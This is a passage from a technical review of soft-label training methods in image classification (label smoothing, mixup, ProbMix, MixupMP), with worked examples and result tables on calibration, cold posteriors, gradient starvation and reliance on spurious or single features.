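Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from the prior. The calibration error fell from 0.038 to 0.017 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.135 to 0.043 on CIFAR-100. These results are close to the 0.010 and 0.035 of an ensemble of five networks, which takes five times the computation. On ImageNet, the error of a 101-layer network fell from 20.72% to 20.23% in a single run.

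These results support smoothing more than they support keeping a posterior. Test error and calibration error depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, and so does the entropy that Joo and colleagues used to detect images from unfamiliar data sets. They compared their method with ordinary training, dropout and ensembles, but not with label smoothing, so they didn't test whether a fixed soft label does as well. The paper describes the method as Bayesian "only about the categorical probability", so it also leaves out uncertainty about the weights.

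### Mixing likelihoods instead of inputs

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, changed a different part of mixup. They kept the two photographs apart, computed the network's prediction for each, and mixed the predictions. Their method, ProbMix, combines the two predicted distributions by log-linear pooling:

p(y | x₁, x₂, λ) ∝ p(y | x₁)^λ × p(y | x₂)^(1−λ)

For classification, this amounts to averaging the logits. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the first photograph and 0.2 for the second. The logit gaps are 2.20 and −1.39, so at λ = 0.7 the pooled gap is 1.12 and the pooled probability is 0.75. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give 0.69. Training then compares the pooled prediction with the two labels, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 as in mixup.

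If the logits are a linear function of the input, the average of two logits is the logit of the average input, so ProbMix and mixup are the same method. El-Laham and colleagues proved this for logistic regression and for linear regression with constant noise. For a deep network, the two methods differ more than one might expect from their formulas, because ProbMix never trains the network on blended inputs and constrains only its predictions for the original examples.

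As a result, ProbMix has a finite optimal logit gap for the original examples, whereas the mixup optimum gives them probability 1. With two balanced classes, α = 1 and all pairs allowed, the ProbMix loss is lowest when every training photograph has a logit gap of about 3.5, or a probability of 0.97 for its class, however flexible the network is. In this respect ProbMix is closer to label smoothing than mixup is.

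El-Laham and colleagues also soften the labels themselves by additive smoothing. A pseudo-count of 0.01 worked best in their test with three ring-shaped classes.

Most of their experiments were on regression, where the network predicts a distribution for a number. In a toy problem, they trained on x between −4 and 4 and tested on x between 4 and 6. Mixup had a lower squared error than ordinary training but a much higher log loss, because its wrong predictions were overconfident. The next table gives the average log loss on eight standard data sets, where lower is better. The last column shows a variant that pools random intermediate features instead of final predictions.

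| Data | Ordinary training | Mixup | ProbMix | ProbMix on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Energy | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Red wine | 1.96 | 1.84 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| Concrete | 4.50 | 3.71 | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Power plant | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 2.82 |
| Yacht | 0.44 | 1.70 | 1.39 | 0.27 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | −1.14 | −1.01 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.89 | −6.15 | −6.36 | −6.13 |

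ProbMix beat mixup on all eight. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviation across the 20 train-test splits, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. On forecasts of four share prices, the results were erratic. For Nvidia, one architecture had an average log loss of 301 with mixup and 9 with ProbMix, while for Royal Caribbean the loss was 0.9 with mixup and 16 with ProbMix. El-Laham and colleagues left images for future work, so it is unknown whether ProbMix improves on mixup for the task that made mixup popular.

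ProbMix is probabilistic but not Bayesian. It has a likelihood but no prior on the network weights, and training returns one network. The mixing weight λ is random, but its Beta distribution stays the same however much data there is.

### Mixup as a prediction of future data

The remaining proposal, Luhuan Wu and Sinead Williamson's *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, does produce a distribution over networks. It starts from the martingale posterior, an alternative to choosing a prior for the parameters. A person who had seen all future data would know the best parameters, so uncertainty about the parameters is uncertainty about the data still to come. One specifies a distribution for future data, then repeatedly simulates a long data set from it and fits the model. The distribution of the fitted parameters is the posterior.

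The simplest version, the Bayesian bootstrap, assumes that future data only repeat past data, in unknown proportions. Each simulation draws random weights for the n observations from a flat Dirichlet distribution and refits the model with them. For the mean of n measurements with standard deviation s, the fitted means have a standard deviation of s/√(n+1), which shrinks as n grows, as a posterior's standard deviation should.

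The Bayesian bootstrap, which randomly reweights the training examples, works badly for networks that classify every training example correctly. With hard labels and weak regularisation, training leads towards the maximum-margin solution, as it does for linear classifiers, and reweighting the examples does not change that solution. Wu and Williamson proved that, under certain conditions on the network, a suitably stabilised Bayesian bootstrap can reach the same solutions as a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starting points. On handwritten digits, both methods had an accuracy of 99.33% when started from the same trained networks.

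They concluded that the simulated future needs new examples, and used mixup to supply them. In the Dirichlet process that inspired their method, the n observations have a total weight of n and the new examples a total weight of c. The method, MixupMP, uses slightly altered copies of the originals, such as random crops, alongside the mixed examples. With r = c/n, each network minimises

(ordinary loss + r × mixup loss) / (1 + r).

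The printed formula for the distribution gives the mixed part a weight of r against n originals, but the weight should be rn, as it is in the algorithm. At r = 0 the method is a deep ensemble. As r goes to infinity, it becomes an ensemble of mixup networks, or ordinary mixup if there is only one network.

The implementation keeps r fixed as the data set grows, which weakens the Bayesian claim. In a Dirichlet process with fixed c, the base distribution has a weight of c/(n+c), which shrinks as n increases. At r = 1, however, c equals n, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 come with 50,000 imaginary examples, and doubling the number of images would double the number of imaginary examples.

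The second choice, replacing the random Dirichlet weights with their averages, has a larger effect. Wu and Williamson justified it by arguing that random weights make little difference to networks that fit all the data. But with fixed weights, every simulated future comes from the same distribution, and in the limit of unlimited simulated data every network minimises the same loss. If that loss has a single minimum, as it does when estimating a mean from n measurements, every simulation gives the same estimate and the posterior has no width. The networks in MixupMP differ only because their starting points and random batches lead the optimisation to different solutions, as in a deep ensemble. This variation may still be useful.

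As a training method, MixupMP did well. Wu and Williamson used wide residual networks, α = 2 and ensembles of four:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 96.12% | 0.020 | 80.82% | 0.048 |
| One network, mixup | 96.88% | 0.086 | 81.83% | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble (r = 0) | 96.83% | 0.008 | 83.28% | 0.031 |
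| MixupMP, r = 0.1 | 97.13% | 0.005 | 84.46% | 0.040 |
| MixupMP, r = 1 | 97.77% | 0.017 | 85.98% | 0.055 |
| Mixup ensemble (r = ∞) | 97.55% | 0.097 | 84.48% | 0.133 |

The mixup ensemble was accurate but badly underconfident, because the individual networks were already underconfident and averaging their predictions lowered confidence further. Adding the original examples to the loss mostly fixed this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, r = 1 gave the best accuracy, log loss and calibration.

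A variant that needs less compute, tested in the same experiments, helps to show how much of this gain comes from having a posterior. It trains one network with dropout and averages 20 predictions with different units switched off. With pure mixup, this network had an accuracy of 96.80% on CIFAR-10 and a calibration error of 0.110. With equal parts original and blended examples (r = 1), accuracy rose to 97.27% and the calibration error fell to 0.012. Both versions average over dropout in the same way, so the improvement must come from the training examples. Training on this equal mix therefore seems to work well, whether or not one accepts the theory that led to it.

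### Counting mixed examples as observations

A data set of 50,000 images has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and each pair can be blended in infinitely many ways. If each blend counted as an observation, drawing more blends could make the posterior as narrow as one liked, even though they add no new information. Suppose two independent measurements of the same quantity each have an error with standard deviation σ. Their average has a standard error of 0.71σ, but someone who treated 1,000 random blends of the two as independent measurements would report 0.03σ.

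Research on Bayesian neural networks has met this problem with flips, crops and other ordinary augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues studied Langevin sampling, which adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights wander through the posterior. If each step uses one of K random versions of an image, then in the long run the sampler follows

prior × Πᵢ Πⱼ p(yᵢ | version j of xᵢ)^(1/K).

Each version therefore counts as 1/K of an observation, and each image still counts as one. Raising the likelihood to the power K would count every version in full. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that counting them in full is right only if the predictions for the different versions are independent. If the augmentation returned the same image every time, raising the likelihood to the power K would count one label K times.

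The right power for real augmentation is presumably somewhere in between, and this question is part of a longer dispute about cold posteriors. A cold posterior is a posterior raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, which makes it narrower. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, but Bayesian neural networks often predict better when T is much lower. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that this advantage disappeared without augmentation, and suggests that lower temperatures may be reasonable with augmentation because the model then observes more data.

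Other papers from 2021 differ on how much of the cold posterior effect augmentation explains. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, used a likelihood that properly accounts for augmentation and still found the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces it with any one of three causes: carefully selected data, augmentation, or a poor prior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, left augmentation out of their experiments to avoid confusing it with other causes. They found that the strength of the effect depended much more on the approximate inference method than on the choice among simple priors. A low best temperature is therefore weak evidence that augmented examples should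 count as extra data.

Changing the temperature can also substitute for an explicit assumption about label noise. Under Laplace's rule with 100 classes, one label gives its class a posterior mean of only 2%. At T = 0.01, the label counts as 100 labels and the mean rises to 50.5%. Keeping T = 1 but reducing the pseudo-count from 1 to 0.01 gives the same mean. Kapoor and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 experiments that the usual likelihood worked best at T = 0.001, while a version with a pseudo-count of one millionth did about equally well at every temperature.

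A single network trained on hard labels tends to be overconfident, so softening its labels can help. Averaging over a posterior can instead make predictions underconfident, which sharpening the labels corrects. Because a full Bayesian treatment already adds its own uncertainty, the uncertainty in mixup's soft labels is not a good reason to call them "Bayesian".

None of these studies examined mixup, and their results apply to it only in part. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) assumes that augmentation leaves label probabilities unchanged, which is plausible for a flipped image of a cat but false for an image that blends a cat with a dog. Under that assumption, it shows that augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect when the altered examples add information about how the data arise. It is unclear what information a blended example adds, since its label comes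 from the mixing rule rather than observation.

One can still run the sampler on mixup, using n times the average mixup loss in place of the negative log-likelihood. The blends together then count as n observations, and the distribution of the weights narrows as n grows. This is probably the closest to a Bayesian version of mixup, although the loss is not a true likelihood and sampling the weights differs from ordinary mixup training.

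*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) accounts for the correlation between altered copies of an example and proves that tempering approximates the correct posterior, matching it in simplified settings. For mixup, the width of the resulting distribution can be calculated exactly in linear regression with a flat prior and known noise. At α = 1, the average mixup loss is ⅔ × (mean of r²) + ⅓ × (mean of r)², where r is the error on an original example. If the inputs are centred, changing the slope affects only the first term, so the loss rises two thirds as fast as in ordinary regression and the distribution is too wide for the slope. Changing the intercept affects both terms, so the loss rises at the normal rate and the width is correct.

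The sampler therefore gives the correct centre for both parameters and the correct standard deviation for the intercept, but the standard deviation of the slope is 1.22 times the correct value. Lowering the temperature to 2/3 would correct the slope's standard deviation but make the intercept's 18% too small, so no single temperature gives the correct posterior, even in this simple model.

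## Why soft labels can favour a single feature

With hard labels, a larger logit gap always lowers the loss, whereas soft labels set a finite target for the gap. One feature may be enough to reach that target, and if it takes the same value in every example of a class, the best linear model uses that feature alone. A finite target therefore does not imply that the model will spread its weight over more features, contrary to the label-based account of mixup.

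### Gradient starvation

The best support for the claim comes from work on gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). If every photograph of a dog contains one feature and only some contain another, a network trained on hard labels learns the common feature faster. As the predicted probability p of the correct class rises towards 1, the gradient on its logit, p − 1, shrinks towards zero, leaving little gradient for learning the rarer feature. In the paper's test of this, a network trained on brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures classified by brightness alone.

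*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formalises this for very wide networks, whose logits are approximately linear in the weights, trained on two classes with hard labels and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength. Its remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. Like label smoothing, this penalty gives each logit a finite target.

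They tested the logit penalty on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the logit penalty, and 73.0% with ordinary training on grey images. They also tested it on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

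These gains are large, but the tuning favoured the method. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for the digits on the test distribution, and used a variant with four tuned settings for the celebrity images. They also found that the penalised network had still learned colour. When shown colour without a digit, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of a digit could outweigh the colour.

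The claim seems to hold here, since a finite target coincided with the use of a second feature. However, a feature that always agrees with the label can produce the right logit for every image, which colour could not do because it disagreed with the label in about 15% of the training images.

### A two-feature example

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input be x = (y, ys), where s is 2 or 6 with equal probability. The first feature could be a watermark that looks the same in every photograph of a class, and the second could be the ears, which are more visible in some photographs than in others. The sign of each feature always matches the label. The model is linear, with logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Multiplying the logit by y gives the margin w₁ + w₂s, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

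Under hard labels, gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the shortest w whose margins are all at least 1. Only the condition for s = 2 binds, so w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The shortest vector that satisfies this is (0.2, 0.4), which gives margins of 1 and 2.6. Both features contribute, but the ears supply at least 80% of every margin.

Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 sets a target of 0.95 for the correct class, which corresponds to a margin of ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The loss is lowest when every example has this margin:

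w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.94 and w₁ + 6w₂ = 2.94.

The only solution is (2.94, 0), so the optimal model ignores the ears. At this point the prediction equals the label on every example and the gradient is zero, so the model gets no further training signal about a second feature. If the second weight started positive, training would drive it to zero, because any weight on s spreads the margins around their target.

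The optimal model under mixup also gives the ears zero weight. A blend has first feature u = λy₁ + (1−λ)y₂ and second feature λy₁s₁ + (1−λ)y₂s₂, while its label depends only on λ and the two classes. For given classes and λ, the second feature averages 4u, since s averages 4. Cross-entropy is convex in the logit, so replacing s₁ and s₂ by their mean lowers the average loss unless w₂ = 0. After the replacement, the logit is (w₁ + 4w₂)u, which the weights (w₁ + 4w₂, 0) also produce on the original data. Any model with weight on the ears therefore has a higher average loss than the model with these weights. At α = 1, the optimal weights are about (3.5, 0).

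The same replacement also lowers the loss under hard labels. It turns (0.2, 0.4) into (1.8, 0), which is four times as long. But stretching the original vector to that length lowers the loss further, giving margins of about 4 and 10. When longer weights always help, the best direction is the one with the largest margin per unit of length, which favours features with a large scale. With a finite target, length is not penalised and only the spread of the margins matters.

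Weight decay puts a cost on length, so it can bring the second feature back. The table gives the optimal weights when the loss includes a penalty of (τ/2)‖w‖²:

| Weight decay τ | Hard labels | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite optimum; direction (0.2, 0.4) | (2.94, 0) |
| 0.0005 | (1.33, 2.65) | (2.80, 0.03) |
| 0.01 | (0.82, 1.64) | (1.66, 0.28) |
| 0.1 | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.51, 0.52) |

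At τ = 0.01, the two features already contribute equally to the smoothed model's logit when s = 6. The claim that soft labels use one feature therefore applies only when there is little or no weight decay.

It also assumes that training runs for long enough. From zero weights, gradient descent at first increases the second weight four times as fast as the first. Near the optimum, without weight decay and at a learning rate of 0.01, the second weight takes about 11,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, so a smoothed model still uses the ears if training stops early.

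The squared-logit penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues has its optimum in the same direction, (1, 0), although they designed it to prevent starvation. Their theorem is still correct, because the features in it are the principal directions of the data as the network represents them, which need not correspond to features such as watermarks and ears. In this example, each principal direction combines the watermark and the ears. Going from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0) drops the ears but makes the responses to the two principal directions more balanced, with the weaker response rising from 1/38 of the stronger one to almost half.

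### Theorems for linear classifiers

In *For Better or For Worse?*, Muthu Chidambaram and Rong Ge proved that the example is typical of a broad class of data. They considered two-class linear classifiers on bounded inputs with mean zero, and divided the input coordinates into a low-variance group L and a high-variance group H. The variance is that of yx, the input multiplied by its label, so it measures how much a feature varies within a class.

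Their Theorem 3.3 covers hard labels with weight decay. If for every unit vector in L, some unit vector in H gives a larger margin on every example (Assumption 3.2), then at least half of the optimal weight vector's squared length lies in H. The same holds for the maximum-margin solution, and in the two-feature example H's share is 80%.

Suppose the optimum had weight a along u and a smaller total weight b in H. Moving a small amount d of weight from u to v raises every margin, since v does better than u on every example. The squared length changes from a² + b² to at most (a−d)² + (b+d)², which is smaller when d < a − b. Both the loss and the penalty fall, so the original weights were not optimal.

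Assumption 3.2 requires linearly separable data, although Chidambaram and Ge remark that it does not. The assumption applies to −u as well as u, so there are directions v and v′ in H whose margins exceed those of u and −u, respectively. Adding the two inequalities shows that v + v′ has a positive margin on every example. The theorem therefore covers only data that the high-variance features can separate by themselves.

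Theorems 3.6 and 3.7, on label smoothing and mixup, replace Assumption 3.2 with Assumption 3.5, which requires yx to have a nonzero average in L and a variance of at least some fixed ρ > 0 in every direction within H. Under this assumption, the optimal weight on H goes to zero as the variance in L goes to zero. This holds for label smoothing with every ε strictly between 0 and 1, and for mixup with every symmetric distribution of λ that mixes at least some examples.

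The proof generalises the averaging argument above. Replacing the logits with their averages for given classes and λ gives a lower bound on the loss. If L has almost no variance, a model with weights on L alone can achieve a loss close to this bound. Weights w_H on the other features spread the logits and raise the loss above the bound by at least a constant times ρ‖w_H‖².

The printed theorems bound ‖w_H‖ by a constant times the variance in L, but the proof only bounds ‖w_H‖² this way, so the stated rate is too fast. Suppose the first feature in the example is y(1 + δ(s − 4)), which has a within-class variance of 4δ². To keep all margins equal, label smoothing puts a weight of about −2.94δ on the second feature. For small δ, the magnitude of this weight is far larger than any fixed multiple of δ². The weight still goes to zero as δ does, so the main conclusion holds.

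The assumptions of all three theorems can hold for the same data, as they do in the example, so the theorems establish a real difference between using soft labels and using weight decay instead. They do not cover a linear model with both. They also apply only to the optimum for unlimited data, not to the path of gradient descent.

### What carries over to neural networks

Chidambaram and Ge give a weaker result about predictions that holds for any kind of model and any number of classes (Propositions 3.9 and 3.10). The label-smoothing loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant C times the variance of the predicted probabilities within each class. For mixup, the bound uses the variance of the predictions across blends of the same two classes with the same λ. The printed formulas contain the variance of a conditional mean, which is zero for a fixed class and λ, but the argument concerns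 the variance of the predictions themselves.

When each input determines its class, the bound for label smoothing follows from Pinsker's inequality. The excess loss on an example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q′‖p) between the smoothed label q′ and the prediction p, which is at least half the squared distance between them. Averaged over a class, the squared distance to a fixed q′ is at least the variance of p, so the bound holds with C = 1/2.

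This derivation doesn't require ε > 0, so it also holds for hard labels, and ordinary training satisfies the same bound. The propositions are correct in this reading, but they don't distinguish soft labels from hard ones. The difference is in the logits. With hard labels, once all predictions are close to certainty, the logits can spread by any amount with almost no effect on the loss.

For evidence about neural networks, then, we have to turn to experiments. Chidambaram and Ge trained residual networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times per setting. All the networks had a weight decay of 0.0005, and some also had label smoothing with ε = 0.1 or mixup with α = 1. They measured the variance of the second-to-last layer's activations within each class of test images, added up over all units and averaged over classes. Each cell gives the test error, then this variance:

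| Network and data | Weight decay only | With label smoothing | With mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 8.40%; 198 | 7.96%; 33 | 5.90%; 18 |
| 50 layers, CIFAR-10 | 7.36%; 551 | 7.24%; 6 | 5.41%; 95 |
| 101 layers, CIFAR-10 | 6.87%; 491 | 6.90%; 2,280 | 5.23%; 1,701 |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-100 | 31.59%; 673 | 28.55%; 55 | 26.83%; 82 |
| 50 layers, CIFAR-100 | 29.41%; 310 | 28.58%; 13 | 24.94%; 23 |
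| 101 layers, CIFAR-100 | 28.69%; 283 | 27.74%; 12 | 23.55%; 115 |

In five of the six rows, soft labels reduced the variance by more than half. The exception is the 101-layer network on CIFAR-10, where the variance rose with both methods and differed greatly between runs. Chidambaram and Ge suspected that the smaller batch size was the cause but did not investigate it.

The paper describes the link between low variance and low error as a correlation, but the correlation is loose. Label smoothing had lower variance than mixup in four of the six rows, yet mixup had lower error in all six. The variance measure also depends on the overall scale of the activations, which can shrink when soft labels keep the logits small.

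A network can have low variance in a hidden layer and still rely on many features of the image. For example, a network that averages evidence from ears, whiskers and fur can produce steadier activations than one that uses only ears. Zhou and colleagues associated the tight clusters with a loss of diversity within classes, and *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) interprets label smoothing as a form of compression. Both accounts are consistent with a model that discards information it doesn't need to predict the label, but that information may be noise or a useful second feature.

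### Tests with planted features

Chidambaram and Ge tested reliance on a feature directly by building one into the data. They began with synthetic data in ten dimensions, five constant within each class and five highly variable. With label smoothing or mixup, the weights of logistic regression on the variable dimensions quickly fell to almost zero as the smoothing became stronger, whereas with weight decay they never fell that low.

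They then took two classes each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and replaced the first pixel value of every training image with 0.1 times its label. The test images kept their original pixels, so a model that relied on the planted value would fail. They trained logistic regression with weight decay at 20 strengths up to 0.1, label smoothing at 20 values of ε up to 0.75, and mixup at 20 values of α up to 8. Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and mixup, but much lower with any positive amount of weight decay. In the models trained with soft labels, the planted pixel also had a large weight relative to all the other pixels.

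However, ordinary training without weight decay also had a high test error. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay protects against the planted pixel, not that soft labels make a model more vulnerable to it. Chidambaram and Ge attributed the failure of ordinary training to the Adam optimiser and to training that was probably too short to reach the maximum-margin solution.

The optimiser may also explain much of the failure with soft labels. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so it can raise a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.005, at every step, however small the feature is. With Chidambaram and Ge's batch size and number of epochs, the CIFAR-10 models took about 2,000 steps, enough for a weight of about 10. The results were the same when the planted value was only 0.00001. At that value, a weight of 10 adds 0.0001 to a training logit, far too little to reach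 any target. But the original pixels in the test images have a standard deviation of about 1, so the same weight adds noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to their logits. The theorems therefore cannot explain the high error, at least for the smallest planted values.

Combining soft labels with weight decay did not help, but the test was inconclusive because the added weight decay was only 0.0005, while the smallest positive value in the sweep that succeeded was about 0.005. In the two-feature example, a weight decay of 0.0005 hardly changes the smoothed solution, and larger amounts bring back the second feature. An experiment with the same weight decay for hard and soft labels would be more informative.

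A final test used handwritten digits, with a different faint background colour for each of the ten classes in training and the colours permuted in the test set. A network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units again had a high test error with label smoothing or mixup at every setting, and a much lower error with any positive weight decay. The colours had to be faint for weight decay to work, because weight decay favours features with a large scale. This agrees with the result for the brightened dogs and darkened cats, where the planted feature was constant and strong, and a network trained on hard labels used only that feature.

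The planted-feature tests cover only logistic regression and one small network. They support the prediction that soft labels do not protect against a faint, perfectly consistent artefact, but they are weak evidence that soft labels cause the problem in large image classifiers.

### How much variance is too much?

Few real features are exactly constant. Beck and colleagues showed that label smoothing and other convex logit penalties lead to Fisher's discriminant when the data are Gaussian, which determines how much this variation matters. For a given mean margin, more spread can only raise the average of a convex loss. Lengthening the weight vector cannot change the ratio of spread to mean, so the best direction is the one with the smallest ratio, w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of yx.

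If the features vary independently, each one gets a weight proportional to its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the ears are Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, as s has in the example, and the watermark has mean 1 and some variation of its own:

| Standard deviation of the watermark | Weights, watermark : ears | Ears' share of the average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 0 | 0% |
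| 0.1 | 100 : 1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 4 : 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 80% |

Reliance on one feature is the extreme case. When both features vary by half their mean, they contribute equally, because averaging two independent features gives steadier margins than using either alone. Soft labels can therefore lead a model to use several features if none is reliable enough alone. Mixing inputs also favours learning several features, for reasons that depend on how networks train and not just on the labels.

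With unlimited data, hard labels would give the same weights as in the last three rows. Gaussian classes overlap, so ordinary logistic regression also has a finite optimum, and that optimum lies in Fisher's direction too. The choice between hard and soft labels matters when the training set is separable, which often happens by chance when there are many features and few examples.

Beck and colleagues analysed this case with a model in which one coordinate contains the label and the rest contain only noise. With d coordinates and random labels, N points are usually separable if N is below 2d. Ordinary training can then separate the examples partly by their noise, which lowers accuracy on new data. If the signal coordinate is constant within each class, any convex logit penalty avoids this as long as N exceeds d. Only the signal gives every training example the same margin, so the optimal model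 uses it alone and classifies new examples perfectly. Logit penalties thus halve the number of examples needed. Weight decay did not have this effect in their simulations.

With a weak penalty and N ≈ 1.4d, the model first fitted the noise and only much later moved to the signal. This delay grew without limit as the penalty went to zero. Such delayed generalisation is known as grokking. The ears in the two-feature example disappear slowly for the same reason. In both cases, the loss is almost flat in the direction that still needs to change.

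When the signal itself varies, a logit penalty can do better or worse than ordinary training, depending on the scale of the noise. With N above d, accuracy under the penalty is the same at any noise scale, because the weights on the noise grow as the noise shrinks. The penalty therefore helps when the noise is large, but ordinary training does better when it is small, because the maximum-margin solution avoids the large weights needed to fit examples by their noise.

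Beck and colleagues tested these predictions on images of planes and cats, training a linear classifier on the frozen features of an 18-layer residual network. Accuracy jumped when they added a squared-logit penalty, then changed little as they strengthened it. The penalty also made the classifier less sensitive to an artificial increase in noise. They did not train a whole network, so it remains open whether the same preference affects which features a network learns in its earlier layers.

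### When the preference helps

A preference for consistent features helps when the consistent feature is the one that still predicts the label on data from a different distribution. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied such a case, using data with one stable coordinate equal to the label, a spurious coordinate ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with hard labels. It classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

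The model had used the large spurious feature for the 90% of examples where it worked and memorised the others by their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the spurious feature than on the stable one if the spurious feature is large enough and has few exceptions, and there are enough noise coordinates. They also proved that a model with equal margins on all training examples must use the stable feature alone if there are more examples than coordinates.

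Label smoothing with two classes sets the same target margin for every example, and here the stable feature can reach it. The equal-margin theorem therefore applies to the smoothed optimum. When ε = 0.1, this optimum puts a weight of 2.94 on the stable feature and zero on all others. Puli and colleagues designed other losses that also fall up to some margin and rise beyond it. On several image and text tasks, these losses reduced reliance on spurious features without using labels that identify those features.

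Transforming the inputs can have a similar effect even with hard labels. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whitened the features, transforming them to be uncorrelated and have the same overall variance. They showed that the maximum-margin solution then minimises the average squared margin, subject to every margin being at least 1. In the two-feature example this gives (1, 0), the same direction as label smoothing. They also tested whitening on synthetic data like those of Puli and colleagues, with a spurious feature five times as large as the stable one. Out-of-distribution accuracy was almost perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples.

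Holstege and colleagues justify whitening by observing that spurious features tend to lie in directions of large overall variance. The planted pixel is a counterexample, since it varies very little but always predicts the label correctly. Whitening would enlarge it to the same scale as the other features.

Exceptions in the training data also explain why the two experiments with coloured digits gave opposite results. Pezeshki and colleagues used colours that disagreed with the label in about 15% of the training images, and a finite logit target helped the network to use shape. Chidambaram and Ge used colours without exceptions, so the network could fit the soft labels without using the digits' shapes. The experiments also used different penalties and networks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the linear theory. If even a few cats in the training set lacked the watermark,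 the watermark alone could no longer give every cat the target logit, and a model trained on soft labels could reduce its loss by also using the ears.

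## When mixing inputs helps a model learn several features

A photograph may not show every feature that identifies an object. A car seen from the front shows its headlights but may hide its wheels, and a car seen from the side may show its wheels but hide its headlights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, built a theory of what networks learn from such images. Two later papers proved that, on similar data, mixup makes a network learn features that ordinary training misses. Their theorems are the best support for the claim that mixup discourages reliance on a single feature, although one proof depends mainly on soft labels and the other on mixed inputs.

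### Multi-view data

Allen-Zhu and Li call data multi-view if each class has several features and any one of them usually identifies it. Their introductory example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in 10%. A network trained on hard labels soon learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the images. Gradient starvation then hinders learning of the other feature. The remaining 10% of images are too few for the network to learn it from, so the network memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy.

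Their Theorem 1 proves this for a two-layer convolutional network and many classes. If a share μ of the images shows mainly one feature, the test error lies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, because for about half of these images the network has learned the feature they lack.

The network learns one feature much better than the other because, for weak signals, each unit's output grows as the fourth power of the signal. The gradient is then proportional to the cube of the current response, which magnifies small differences between the random starting weights. If the responses to two equally common features start at 0.11 and 0.10, the second has reached only 0.23 when the first reaches 1. Growth has nearly stopped by then, so the random starting weights determine which feature keeps the other from being learned.

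Networks with different starting weights therefore learn different features, and averaging their outputs combines those features. On CIFAR-100, ten 34-layer residual networks had an average accuracy of 71.7%, while their averaged outputs reached 76.9%. There is also some direct evidence that real images offer several features that are each sufficient for classification. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a wide network on the intermediate channels of another network, and the wide network reached 81.2% accuracy with all the channels and 80.1% with an eighth of them.

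A single network distilled from the ten reached 73.7%. In the theory, such a student network learns both features of every class. A picture of a car may contain a faint trace of a cat feature, such as a headlight that resembles a cat's eye. The trace affects the ensemble's output, so the student has to learn the cat feature to match that output, even if it already classifies every training image correctly.

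These soft labels help because they depend on what each image shows. Label smoothing gives every image of a car the same label. Mixup's labels depend only on the classes of the two images and the mixing weight, so they carry no information about which features are visible. If mixup helps with multi-view data, it must do so in another way.

### Midpoint mixup

*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies the limit α → ∞, where λ is always one half. In the paper's simplest data model, an image is βv₁ + (1−β)v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the two features of its class and β is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9. An image with less of one feature therefore has more of the other.

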